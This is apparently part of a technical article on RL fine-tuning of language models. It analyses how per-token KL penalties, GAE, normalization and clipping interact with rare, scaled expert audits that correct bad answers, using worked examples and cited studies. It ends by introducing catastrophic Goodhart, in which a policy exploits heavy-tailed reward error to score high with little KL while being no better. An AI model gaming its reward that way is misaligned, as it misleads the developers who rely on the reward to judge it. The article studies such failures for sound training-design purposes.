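An expert scores a whole response once. Training code could also apply the KL penalty as a single number, but usually splits it into one piece per token. The total is the same either way, but the algorithm can share credit among the tokens differently. If it gives more weight to rewards that come soon after a token, it increases the penalty's influence relative to the expert's score.

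### The reward at each token

Because token probabilities multiply, a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Let ℓ_t be the log-ratio of token t given everything before it, and let T be the last position. Subtracting β times the whole log-ratio from the scaled audit reward then amounts to giving a reward at every position:

r_t = −β ℓ_t, for t before T

r_T = −β ℓ_T + m · r(y)/q

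The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a KL penalty on every token with a single reward at the end as the usual arrangement. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) wrote the reward as a vector of zeros with the score in the last position, and subtracted β times the KL estimate at each token.

Suppose a model answers a question about combining two drugs, with β = 0.05 and q = 0.01, and the expert would score its answer 1. With invented log-ratios, the rewards look like this:

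| Token | Log-ratio | Reward without audit | Reward with audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.60 | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| , | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| they | 0.10 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| interact | −0.20 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| (end of response) | 0.00 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 0.50 | −0.025 | 99.975 |

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that this token-level view is equivalent to treating the whole response as one action if later rewards are not discounted.

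### Comparing sizes and noise

In a 500-token response with a mean log-ratio of 0.02 per token, the log-ratios total 10 nats. At β = 0.05, each such response carries a penalty of about 0.5 reward units. Suppose the expert would score every response 1 but audits only 1% of them, and each audited score is multiplied by 100. Over a hundred responses, the audit rewards total about 100 and the penalties about 50. The expert's reward is twice the penalty on average, even though about 99 of the hundred responses receive only the penalty.

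The audits are also far noisier than the penalty. The scaled reward has a variance of 99. When two policies are close, the mean square of a token's log-ratio is about twice its mean, or 0.04 here. If the tokens' deviations are uncorrelated, the summed log-ratio over 500 tokens has a variance of about 20, and multiplying by β² gives a penalty variance of about 0.05. The reward's variance is therefore about 2,000 times larger than the penalty's, and its standard deviation is about 45 times larger.

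Audit noise exceeds KL noise unless the fault is very rare. If the expert gives −1 to a fault and 0 to everything else, the variance of the scaled reward is roughly the fault rate divided by the audit rate q. At a 1% audit rate, this variance falls to the level of the KL noise when one response in 2,000 contains the fault. A noisy KL estimate is therefore rarely the main reason that a run loses a correction.

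Unlike the expert reward, the penalty acts at every step. Estimating the average penalty to within 10% takes about 20 responses, while estimating the average scaled reward equally well takes about 9,900. Each update therefore pulls the policy towards the reference by close to the intended amount. The expert reward moves the policy in rare, large steps, and some updates, the KL-only steps, contain no audit.

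### How a final reward fades

PPO does not simply give each token the total reward of its response. It trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward still to come from each position. Call that prediction V_t. The algorithm compares successive predictions,

δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

and combines them into an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better a token was than the policy's average choice:

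A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

Generalized advantage estimation uses a number λ, between 0 and 1, to reduce the influence of distant and noisy terms. A common setting is 0.95.

If the critic is uninformative and predicts the same value everywhere, each δ before the last is just the token's own KL penalty, and the audit reward appears only in the last one. For a token 100 steps earlier, the audit reward has a weight of 0.95^100, or 0.006, so a scaled reward of 100 contributes 0.6. Averaged over audited and unaudited responses, the expert's reward of 1 contributes 0.006, while the token's own penalty keeps its full weight.

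The effect on a correction can be large. In the two-response example, let one token decide between the good and bad answers, and let the text after it have the same log-ratios on average in both cases. Training settles where the faded reward balances the penalty at that token. If the audit has weight w, the log-odds of the bad answer fall by w/β instead of 1/β. With β = 0.5, this gives the following results:

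| Tokens from decision to end | Weight, λ = 0.95 | Bad-answer rate | Weight, λ = 0.99 | Bad-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 7.0% | 0.90 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.006 | 19.8% | 0.37 | 10.7% |
| 500 | practically 0 | 20.0% | 0.007 | 19.8% |

With λ = 1, the rate would be 3.3% at any distance. The calculation does not depend on the audit probability q, so with the same uninformative critic, a run would settle at these rates even if the expert read every response.

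A good critic prevents the problem. If it has learned that the bad answer leads to a low score, its prediction drops as soon as the model writes the deciding token, and the drop counts at full weight in that token's δ. But training a critic on rare rewards is known to be hard. Because audited bad answers are scarce and every response contains KL penalties, the critic will probably learn to predict the penalties long before it learns to predict the expert's score.

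### Long reasoning and separate settings for the critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied this decay in long chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With ordinary PPO at λ = 0.95, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

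They found two causes, both in the critic. They had initialized it from a reward model that had learned to score only complete responses, so it gave unfinished ones values that were too low. This made early tokens look better than they were and favoured short responses. The critic's training targets also multiplied the final reward by λ^(T−t), a factor that is almost zero for early tokens in a long response.

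Their remedy was to train the critic in advance on responses from a fixed policy, and then to use λ = 1 for the critic while keeping a lower λ for the policy, or actor. With an 8,000-token context, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The full method scored 41.9, compared with 35.8 for GRPO. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, they also varied the actor's:

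| Actor's λ | Examination score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

A version without separate settings scored 29.4, the same as the run with λ = 1 for both networks. The two also matched on a science test, so they were probably the same configuration. If so, the 12.5-point gain from separate settings comes from a less noisy policy gradient, and none of the reported comparisons isolates the harm from a fading reward.

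Every response in these runs had a reward, and β was 0, so the experiments did not test a faded reward against a KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues also argue that any critic can be used with a separate λ without biasing the policy gradient. That is true of the critic's prediction at the current token, which serves only as a baseline. But when the actor's λ is below 1, the critic's predictions at later tokens partly replace the actual final reward. If the critic is uninformative, the audit reward still fades as in the earlier table, whatever the critic's λ.

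Setting λ = 1 for the actor as well removes the fading. GRPO avoids it by giving every token the same response-level advantage. Both approaches add noise, because an audit reward of 100 then acts on all 500 tokens, including those that had nothing to do with the expert's verdict. Another option is to add up the KL penalties and subtract the total from the reward at the last token. The penalty and the audit reward then fade at the same rate, and the balance in the example returns to 3.3% if the two answers are equally long. However, the policy would learn very slowly at early tokens.

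### A token's effect on later tokens

A different error arises when the penalty is in the loss. Programs often compute a KL loss at each token and add up the losses. The sum equals the KL divergence of the whole response, but its gradient is not the gradient of that divergence. An early token affects which contexts the model reaches later, and therefore how far the model diverges from the reference there, but the per-token losses treat those contexts as fixed.

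Tang and Munos derive the missing part by starting with the gradient for a whole response, which multiplies the sum of all log-ratios by the sum of all ∇log π terms. Expanding the product pairs every token's log-ratio with every token's ∇log π. Pairs in which the log-ratio comes from an earlier token average to zero, because the model had already written that token before it chose the current one. Removing them leaves

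∇KL = E[ Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) ∇log π(y_t) ]

where π(y_t) is the probability of token t given the tokens before it. This is the *reward-to-go* form, in which each token answers for its own log-ratio and all later ones. A sum of separate token losses, even with the correct gradient for each token, keeps only ℓ_t in the brackets. Computing each token's KL exactly over the whole vocabulary reduces noise but does not restore the missing terms.

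With k3 as the token loss, each token contributes a forward-KL gradient, but the contexts come from the policy, whereas the forward KL of a whole response needs contexts from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the sum of these gradients is not even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses.

The missing terms can affect a correction. Suppose that in the two-response example, training has also changed the explanation that follows the good answer, adding 1 nat of KL. With that explanation and the expert's scores held fixed and β = 0.5, the full gradient includes an extra penalty of 0.5 on the good answer at the deciding token, and the bad-answer rate settles at 8.4%. Separate token losses omit this penalty, and the rate settles at 3.3%. The partial gradient helps the correction here, but it would equally help a bad decision that led to heavily changed text.

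Tang and Munos tested the whole-response gradient in their distillation experiment, in which a small model imitates a larger one. It reduced the KL divergence faster than the best token-level loss. Using the reward-to-go form or subtracting the average of the other responses reduced the divergence even faster.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, instead recommend separate token losses for long reasoning and for agents. They argue that a whole-response KL penalizes each token for divergence that occurs much later, and that token losses work better when responses are long and rewards are reliable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response KL, averaged 10.6% over seven datasets, compared with 31.2% for GRPO with token losses. WARP also pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own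 past weights, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because adding such an average to GRPO raised its score to 34.8%.

Noise probably explains part of the disagreement. For the first token of the 500-token response above, the reward-to-go sum has a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats, compared with 0.2 for the token's own log-ratio. Distillation has no other objective, so a correct KL gradient justifies that noise. In search training, the KL term serves only to keep a reward-driven run stable. Unlike either, a run with rare audits needs the right balance between reward and penalty, and the partial gradient changes that balance by an amount that depends on the text after each decision.

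Putting k1 in the reward gives the reward-to-go form automatically when λ = 1. At λ = 0.95 with an uninformative critic, each token's advantage depends mainly on the next 20 or so log-ratios, and λ = 0 gives the partial gradient again. Lowering λ therefore removes most of the later penalties and the audit reward from a token's advantage, but always keeps the token's own penalty.

### Summing or averaging over tokens

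The summed penalty grows with response length, but the audit reward does not. At 0.02 nats per token and β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for a 50-token response and 0.5 for a 500-token response. This follows from the objective, since the longer response has diverged more in total. A β chosen on short answers can therefore be too strong for long ones. The penalty also favors cutting text in which the policy differs from the reference.

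Some systems divide the KL penalty by the response's length, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). If they leave the audit reward unchanged, the 500-token response has a penalty of 0.001, and its effective β is 500 times smaller. Switching from summing to averaging without changing β therefore almost removes the penalty. Averaging also penalizes the same change less in a long response than in a short one, so a policy can reduce the penalty for a large change by writing more.

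Dividing the whole loss, including the reward term, preserves the balance between the audit reward and the KL penalty. The PPO procedure that Brown and colleagues set out does this by averaging the loss over all tokens in a batch. Dividing each response's loss by its own length also preserves the balance within the response, but an audited fault in a 1,000-token answer then affects each token only a tenth as much as the same fault in a 100-token answer.

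*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also warns that a word split into more tokens receives a higher total penalty. With k1 this need not happen, because the log-ratios of the pieces add up to the log-ratio of the word. If the first piece nearly determines the rest, the later pieces add almost nothing. Splitting matters when a program averages over tokens or changes each token's log-ratio before adding.

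One such change is to replace every negative log-ratio with zero, as the training library AlpacaFarm does. Sun and colleagues note that this reduces variance but biases the estimate, and the bias accumulates with length. If the log-ratios in the 500-token example are roughly normal, the change raises their average from 0.02 to 0.09 and the response's total penalty from 10 nats to 45. Most of that penalty comes from noise that negative log-ratios would otherwise have cancelled.

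In Sun and colleagues' runs, the choice of penalty hardly affected the win rate. They trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.2% of the model's parameters, and compared the results with an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 47.5% with the altered penalty, 46.7% with the ordinary one and 48.2% with none. Training so few weights may itself have kept the model close to the reference.

### Decisions that turn on a few tokens

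Because the penalty adds up over tokens, correcting one decision can incur a much smaller penalty than correcting a whole passage. In the two-response example, reducing bad answers from 20% to 3.3% requires a KL divergence of 0.124 nats, compared with 10 nats for the 500-token response above. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generalize this point in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*. They divide a model's reasoning into long stretches of generated text and brief decisions to stop or try again. The final reward weights both alike, but the KL penalty has hundreds of terms for a stretch of text and only one for a decision. They conclude that the penalty restricts text generation while leaving decisions relatively free.

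They assume that the log-ratio of a decision is about as large as that of an ordinary token. This does not hold for a successful correction, which concentrates a large change in one place. Their experiments also do not test the claim about KL, because they compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on multiplication problems and did not vary the penalty.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied such decisions. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out its working, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. The reward was 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise. Success depended on a few *critical tokens*, such as the comma that continues a list of digits where the model had learned to close the bracket. A mistake at one of these tokens always led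 to a wrong answer, and the pretrained model's predictions were much less certain there than elsewhere.

With an ordinary KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose during training but often fell back to its initial level. Multiplying each token's penalty by a high power of the reference model's certainty let the model learn the right choices and keep them, and significantly raised its accuracy. Certainty here is one minus the ratio of the next-token distribution's entropy to its maximum possible entropy.

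Few experiments in this area come closer than this one to a penalty undoing a correction, but the penalty was very strong. Its coefficient was 5 and the reward never exceeded 1, so at the point where reward and penalty balance, the odds of the right choice at a token could rise by at most a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. A penalty that worked exactly as intended would also have held the model near its starting point, so the experiment shows that a penalty can reverse a correction, but not that the penalty was applied incorrectly.

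The weighting almost removed the penalty on the critical tokens. With the power of 150 used in the main comparison, a token with certainty 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty, while one with certainty 0.87, roughly that of the critical tokens, keeps less than a billionth. In a separate test with nine random seeds, powers from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the ordinary penalty, though with wide error margins. Training became unstable at a power of 1,000, and results were far worse at 10,000.

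For expert audits, the method helps only where the reference model is unsure. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a power of 150, less than 0.1% of the penalty remains at the deciding token if the reference gives the bad answer 20% of the time, but about 90% remains if it gives the bad answer 99.9% of the time. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with overconfidence, and confident mistakes are among those an expert most needs to correct.

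### KL-regularised Q-learning

Brown and colleagues build the penalty into the model's prediction of reward. Their method, KL-regularised Q-learning or KLQ, uses an *action value* Q, which predicts the reward still to come, less later KL penalties, if the model writes a particular token next. The best policy for a given Q has the same form as the optimum for whole responses, but applies to one token at a time:

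π(token) = π_ref(token) exp( (Q − V)/β )

Here V is the value of the context before the token. Rearranging gives Q = β log(π/π_ref) + V, so β times a token's log-ratio is a prediction of how much that token is worth relative to V. KLQ fits this prediction to the rewards that follow. It samples responses and computes a target for every token by adding up later prediction errors with weights λ, λ² and so on. It then minimizes the squared difference between Q and the target. Changing Q changes the token probabilities directly, so KLQ has no separate policy loss.

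A squared-error loss fits the average of its targets, so scaling the audit rewards still works on average, unlike in methods that exponentiate each noisy reward. But KLQ still gives a final reward less weight at earlier tokens. With an uninformative V, the prediction error at a token before the last is −β times its log-ratio, as in PPO, and the audit reward again has a weight of only 0.006 at a token 100 steps earlier when λ = 0.95. Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO.

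They compared the two methods on summarizing forum posts and writing single replies in a dialogue, using billion-parameter language models. The methods earned similar rewards, both overall and at a given KL. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength they tried, but each comparison used only 32 prompts and the uncertainty was wide. A reward model scored every response, so a critic had far more to learn from than 1% audits would provide.

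## Setting a fixed coefficient and predicting what happens between audits

A developer who puts k1 in the reward, sets λ to 1 and sums the penalty over tokens follows the correct expected gradient, as long as no clipping or normalization interferes. The remaining choice is β, which determines how far the expert's rewards can move the policy and how quickly the policy drifts back during the many updates without an audit.

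### Choosing β from a target failure rate

In log-odds, the formula for the optimum becomes a simple sum. Dividing the optimal probability of the bad answer by that of the good one cancels Z and leaves

L_opt = L_ref + (r_bad − r_good)/β

where L is log(p/(1 − p)) for the bad answer and L_ref is its value under the reference policy. In the two-response example, L_ref is −1.39. A bad-answer rate of 1% corresponds to −4.60, so a reward of −1 has to lower the log-odds by 3.21. That requires β = 1/3.21, or 0.31. The table gives the values for other targets, always starting from 20%.

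| Target bad-answer rate | Fall in log-odds | β | KL at the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.23 | 0.037 |
| 5% | 1.56 | 0.64 | 0.094 |
| 1% | 3.21 | 0.31 | 0.181 |
| 0.1% | 5.52 | 0.18 | 0.217 |
| 0.01% | 7.82 | 0.13 | 0.222 |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters. If the expert scored the bad answer −10, the 1% target would need a β of 3.1.

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) derives the same rule for a checker that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. He argues that developers should choose a target success rate and calculate β from it, because β has no clear meaning by itself. For a target of 90% correct, β is 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Using the same β for reference models with different initial success rates therefore sets different targets.

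The rule requires an estimate of the reference model's success rate, and Dymetman suggests running the checker on a batch of that model's outputs to get it. When the checker is an expert, this takes audits, but not many. If 100 audits put the failure rate at 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and changing the failure rate by that much in either direction only moves β between 0.29 and 0.34.

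A bigger difficulty is that one β has to serve every prompt. With β at 0.31, a reward of −1 cuts a 20% failure rate to 1% and a 50% failure rate to 3.9%. But on a prompt where the reference model fails 99% of the time, the optimal policy still fails 80% of the time. Cutting the failure rate on that prompt to 1% would require a β of 0.11, or a reward of about −2.9 at the same β of 0.31.

Published runs often use much smaller coefficients. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares GRPO's original default of 0.04 with 0.001. The model trained with 0.001 scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on three of four tests and 0.6 points lower on the fourth. In mathematics training, *AGPO* (2026) tried 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 and got slightly better scores with no penalty, although accuracy in that setting declined after hundreds of updates.

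A middle value worked best in other experiments. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), 0.03 beat both a larger and a smaller coefficient. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) trained a language-model agent to play Crafter, a survival game, and found that 0.1 worked best. At 0.05 the agent made a single plan at the start of each game, and at 0.3 it attempted many invalid actions. None of these runs used rare audits, and their best values span two orders of magnitude, so they are a poor guide to setting β for an expert's rewards.

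By the formula above, when β is 0.04, a reward of −1 can lower the bad answer's log-odds by 25, which nearly eliminates it. A developer who uses that value and still sees 5% bad answers late in a run should look for another cause, such as slow learning or something that shrinks the expert's reward before the update.

A very small β can also leave the policy with too little variety. An expert who only marks bad answers gives the policy no reason to keep several good ones, but the penalty does. In theory even a tiny β is enough, because the optimal policy always keeps the good answers in their original proportions. Dymetman shows that this can fail when the model cannot represent the optimal policy. He used a toy task with 27 possible sequences, nine of them correct, and a policy too simple to link the first token to the last. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on three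 sequences. At 0.1, it put 97% on just one. The effect should be weaker in a large language model, which is far more flexible, but any model can easily concentrate on one safe answer.

### The force on the log-odds

The optimum is where training should end up. To predict what happens along the way, we need the size of each push. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for a softmax policy that chooses between a good and a bad answer. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to L is 1 − p for the bad answer and −p for the good one. Weighting each by how often the policy gives that answer, the expected update is

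E[ΔL] = η p(1 − p) (R_bad − R_good)

where η is the learning rate and R is an answer's average reward.

Now include the penalty in the reward. The bad answer has −1 − β log(p/p_ref), and the good one has −β log((1 − p)/(1 − p_ref)). Their difference is −1 − β(L − L_ref), which gives

E[ΔL] = −η p(1 − p) − ηβ p(1 − p)(L − L_ref)

The first term comes from the expert's reward. The second is the restoring force of the KL penalty, which, like a spring's, is zero at the reference policy and grows with the displacement in log-odds. Both terms contain the factor p(1 − p), so it affects the speed of training but not the balance point, where the displacement is −1/β.

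Rad and colleagues prove that for any β above zero there is exactly one balance point, and that training moves there on average from any starting point. If the reward does not distinguish good answers from bad ones, the balance point is the reference policy. They calculate the penalty's force with the natural gradient, which rescales updates according to how much they change the policy's probabilities. This removes the factor p(1 − p) from the penalty's force on the log-odds, but their reward term keeps it. In their combined equation, the penalty therefore grows stronger relative to the reward as bad answers become rare. An ordinary training program applies the same gradient to both terms, so the reward does not have this disadvantage. Their experiments used no KL penalty, so they did not test this part of the theory.

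A real model has many good and many bad answers, and training may change the mix within each group. Rad and colleagues show that the force also depends on these changes. If other rewards have moved the mix of good answers 1 nat away from the original, while the mix of bad answers is unchanged, the log-odds of a bad answer settle 1 higher. With β = 0.31, the failure rate would settle at 2.7% instead of 1%. To reach 1%, the developer would need a β of 0.24.

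### One audited fault every 48 steps

This example again uses β = 0.5, for which the optimum is 3.3% bad answers. Each batch has 64 responses, and the expert audits 1% of responses. The learning rate is 1, so the program adds the batch's average gradient directly to the log-odds.

At the optimum, a batch contains about two bad answers, and the expert audits a bad one about once every 48 steps. Its scaled reward of −100, multiplied by 1 − p and averaged over the batch, lowers the log-odds of a bad answer by about 1.5. Roughly 98% of updates use only the KL penalty, since an audited good answer scores zero. In each of these updates, the penalty raises the log-odds by 0.5 × 0.032 × 2, or 0.032 on average. Over 48 steps this adds up to about 1.5, which cancels the correction.

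So the penalty undoes each correction and the next audit restores it, but the cycle is less regular than these averages suggest. If the policy starts at the optimum, one audited bad answer reduces the bad-answer rate from 3.3% to 0.7%. The penalty and the audits then both have less effect, because the policy seldom gives the bad answer. The penalty needs about 75 steps to bring the rate back to 3.3%, and the expert has about an even chance of catching another bad answer before then.

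Full auditing produces no such cycle. As *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) points out, reward minus KL penalty is the same for every response at the optimum, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the policy does not move.

How much the policy swings depends on the size of the steps. Each audited fault moves the log-odds by about ηr/(qB), where B is the batch size, and the spring pulls them back at a rate proportional to ηβ. For small steps, the resulting variance of the log-odds around the optimum is about

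η r² / (2β q B)

In the example, this variance is 1.56 at a learning rate of 1 (a standard deviation of 1.25) and 0.16 at a learning rate of 0.1. Making the batch ten times larger has the same effect as cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten. A larger β also reduces the swings, but it moves the optimum.

| Learning rate | Change per audited fault | Steps to fall from 20% to 4% | Long-run average bad-answer rate |
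|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | about 80 | about 1% |
| 0.1 | −0.15 | about 770 | 3.0% |
| 0.01 | −0.015 | about 7,700 | 3.2% |

The steps in the third column follow the expected gradient. The last column approaches the optimum of 3.3% as the steps shrink. With large steps the average is lower, because a big correction moves the policy to a region where it changes slowly. But a mistaken audit would suppress a good answer for just as long. Large steps also make the final checkpoint depend on chance, since the run may end just after an audited fault or at the end of a long gap. Lowering the learning rate late in the run gives quick progress early on and small swings at the end.

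### When corrections are lost

With a fixed β, unbiased gradients and small steps, the KL-only steps between audits don't cause lasting damage. The optimum already accounts for the drift they produce, so the policy just oscillates around it. A correction is lost only if something shrinks the audited updates but not the penalty, as gradient clipping and reward normalization can.

If a share c of the audited reward gets through, the balance point moves from −1/β to −c/β. With β = 0.5, the consequences are severe:

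| Share of audited reward that gets through | Bad-answer rate at the balance point |
|---|---|
| All | 3.3% |
| One half | 8.4% |
| One tenth | 17.0% |
| One hundredth | 19.7% |

A smaller learning rate does not change these figures, because it scales the reward and the penalty equally. Dividing β by the same factor as the reward would restore the balance. At c = 0.1, for example, a β of 0.05 brings the rate back to 3.3%. But c is rarely constant, because clipping removes more from a large reward than from a small one, and normalization depends on the rest of the batch.

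Without a penalty, a weak signal does much less harm. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python code while randomly corrupting the test results used to grade its programs. They measured grading quality as the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong programs accepted. At a quality of 1, accuracy rose by 8.0 percentage points over two passes through the data. At 0.3, it rose by 1.8 or 3.2 points, depending on the type of error. At −0.1, where grading favoured wrong programs, accuracy fell almost to zero. They conclude that noisy grading slows learning but does not change its eventual outcome as long as the quality stays above zero, although their runs were too short to show the final accuracy.

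An expert who audits 1% of responses, with no scaling, is equivalent to a grader of quality 0.01 that accepts every good answer and 99% of bad ones. With β = 0, such a run would move in the right direction very slowly, but with β = 0.5 it would stop at 19.7%, because the penalty limits how far a weak signal can correct the policy.

PPO limits how much each update can change a response's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Rad and colleagues prove that this limit has no effect on the average motion when steps are small. But the audited fault in the 48-step example multiplies the bad answer's probability by 0.23, so PPO's limit could stop most of that correction if the program made it in several smaller steps on the same batch. The penalty's changes are far too small to reach the limit.

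Corrections also disappear if the audits stop while training continues with the penalty. This is the case c = 0, where the balance point is the reference policy. At a learning rate of 1, the bad-answer rate in the example would rise from 3.3% to 10% in about 32 steps, and at 0.01 the same rise would take about 3,200 steps. Corrections on a single topic can disappear in the same way if the expert moves on to other topics. The audit probability therefore has to stay above zero for every kind of prompt that remains in training.

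### Updates that contain only the penalty

KL-only steps are easy to identify in GRPO. If all the responses in a group have the same reward, whether they are all good or all bad, each one's advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) and *PowerAtlas* (2026) both prove that the reward part of the loss then has no gradient, but that a separate KL penalty can still have one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group contributes almost nothing when most of its scores agree, however many of its responses were wrong.

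Suppose the expert is the only source of reward, the policy is near the reference, and each group has eight responses. Under rare audits, about 98.4% of groups then contain no audited bad answer, so all eight rewards are zero. The remaining update is the pull of k3 in the loss. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) calls it a reference pullback and writes it as ηβ(π_ref − π) for each answer's logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability.

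These groups would do no harm if the other 1.6% carried the full scaled reward. In standard GRPO they don't, because normalization shrinks a lone reward of −100 to −2.47. Since the expert audits 1% of bad answers, the average push is that of a reward of −0.025 on every bad answer, instead of −1. The balance points follow from this value:

| β | Bad-answer rate, correct KL gradient in the loss | Bad-answer rate, k3 in the loss |
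|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| 0.04 | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.8% |

With the original default of 0.04, more than half of the bad answers would remain no matter how long training continued. The raw reward is −100, but after normalization the reward that reaches the optimizer is smaller than the coefficient. At 0.001, the correction still works despite the normalization, but slowly. Leaving out the division restores most of the intended balance between reward and KL penalty at any β.

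Learning can also be slow for a reason unrelated to the KL penalty. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study rewards that barely distinguish between the responses a policy is likely to give, as measured by the variance of the reward across responses. They prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, even if the reward ranks every pair of responses correctly. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward with more variance sometimes trained the policy better than the true reward.

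The reward variance that Razin and colleagues discuss is different from the noise that random audits create. In the two-response example, the variance across responses is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at the reference policy and 0.032 at the optimum. Scaling audited rewards by 1/q adds a lot of variance, but this comes from the random choice of what to audit and contains no information about which response is better. Rare audits therefore do not solve the problem they describe, even though the rewards look very large.

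The theorem also holds with a KL penalty. But when k1 is in the reward, low variance alone does not make the penalty dominate, because the gradients from the task reward and the penalty shrink together.

### What the pull is good for

The main benefit of the restoring force is that it limits how much a policy can learn from a handful of audits. Suppose two wordings of an answer are equally good, and the expert's scores for them differ only by chance. At a learning rate of 1, a single audit in the 48-step example can shift the log-odds between the two wordings by 0.8 or more. Without a penalty, nothing reverses this shift, and after several like it the policy may stop using one of the wordings. The penalty makes each chance shift fade, while a real fault repeatedly leads to new audits that renew the correction.

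Some experimental evidence supports this. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when the only reward was a sparse one at the end, with errors increasing during training. However, that penalty measured the distance from the policy that had generated the current batch, not from a frozen reference, so the result is better evidence for limiting individual updates than for keeping the policy close to its starting point. The satellite-imagery runs, which trained on very few examples, are some evidence against a stronger penalty, since the weaker one did slightly better.

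In 2022, Korbak and colleagues offered a more principled defence by interpreting KL-regularized training as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Later papers have built on this interpretation. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes training as moving the policy towards a reweighted copy of the reference policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compares training methods by average reward minus the penalty, because this quantity rises exactly as the policy gets closer to the posterior.

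In the Bayesian reading, β sets how much weight to give the expert's verdict. A reward of −1 with β = 0.31 counts as evidence of about 25 to 1 against the bad answer. With β = 0.5 the odds are about 7 to 1, and with β = 0.04 they are about 70 billion to 1. A developer has reason to use a larger β if the last figure seems absurd, or a smaller one if they trust the expert completely. Between audits, the KL penalty's pull toward the reference policy then keeps a single verdict from changing the policy more than the evidence justifies.

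The analogy to Bayesian updating fails when audits accumulate. A Bayesian who receives ten independent verdicts against an answer combines the evidence from all ten and becomes nearly certain the answer is wrong. The KL-regularized objective depends on the audits only through the average reward, so more audits help the run find the optimum but don't change it. To make repeated verdicts count for more, the developer has to lower β as they come in or change the reference policy.

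A KL penalty can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) compare how many rewards it takes to come within ε of the best achievable objective. Without a KL term, the number grows as 1/ε². With one, it grows as 1/(βε) once ε is small enough. This is because the penalty gives the objective a rounded peak, so a small error in estimating the rewards shifts the policy only slightly and causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. Without the penalty, a small error may switch the best policy abruptly from one answer to another, and the loss is proportional to the error itself.

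The saving can be large. With β = 0.2 and ε = 0.001, the two expressions are 5,000 and 1,000,000, leaving out factors they share. But the first is smaller only if ε is below β. At β = 0.001, for example, a developer who wants to come within 0.01 of the optimum saves nothing. Part of the saving also comes from an easier target, since the optimum here maximizes the penalized objective.

The sample size that Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove sufficient grows with the square of the largest possible reward, so multiplying audit rewards by 100 raises it 10,000-fold. That increase is probably too pessimistic, since the variance of the scaled reward grows only about 100-fold. Their algorithm also does not need scaled rewards. It fits a reward model to the observed scores by least squares and then computes the optimal policy from that model, so it can use the expert's original scores on audited responses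 and ignore the rest. The guarantee applies to that procedure and does not establish how quickly a policy gradient would learn.

### Large rewards and catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a known weakness of KL penalties when the reward is the sum of true quality and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not vanishingly rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model while being no better than that model. At first sight, this seems to rule out scaled audits.

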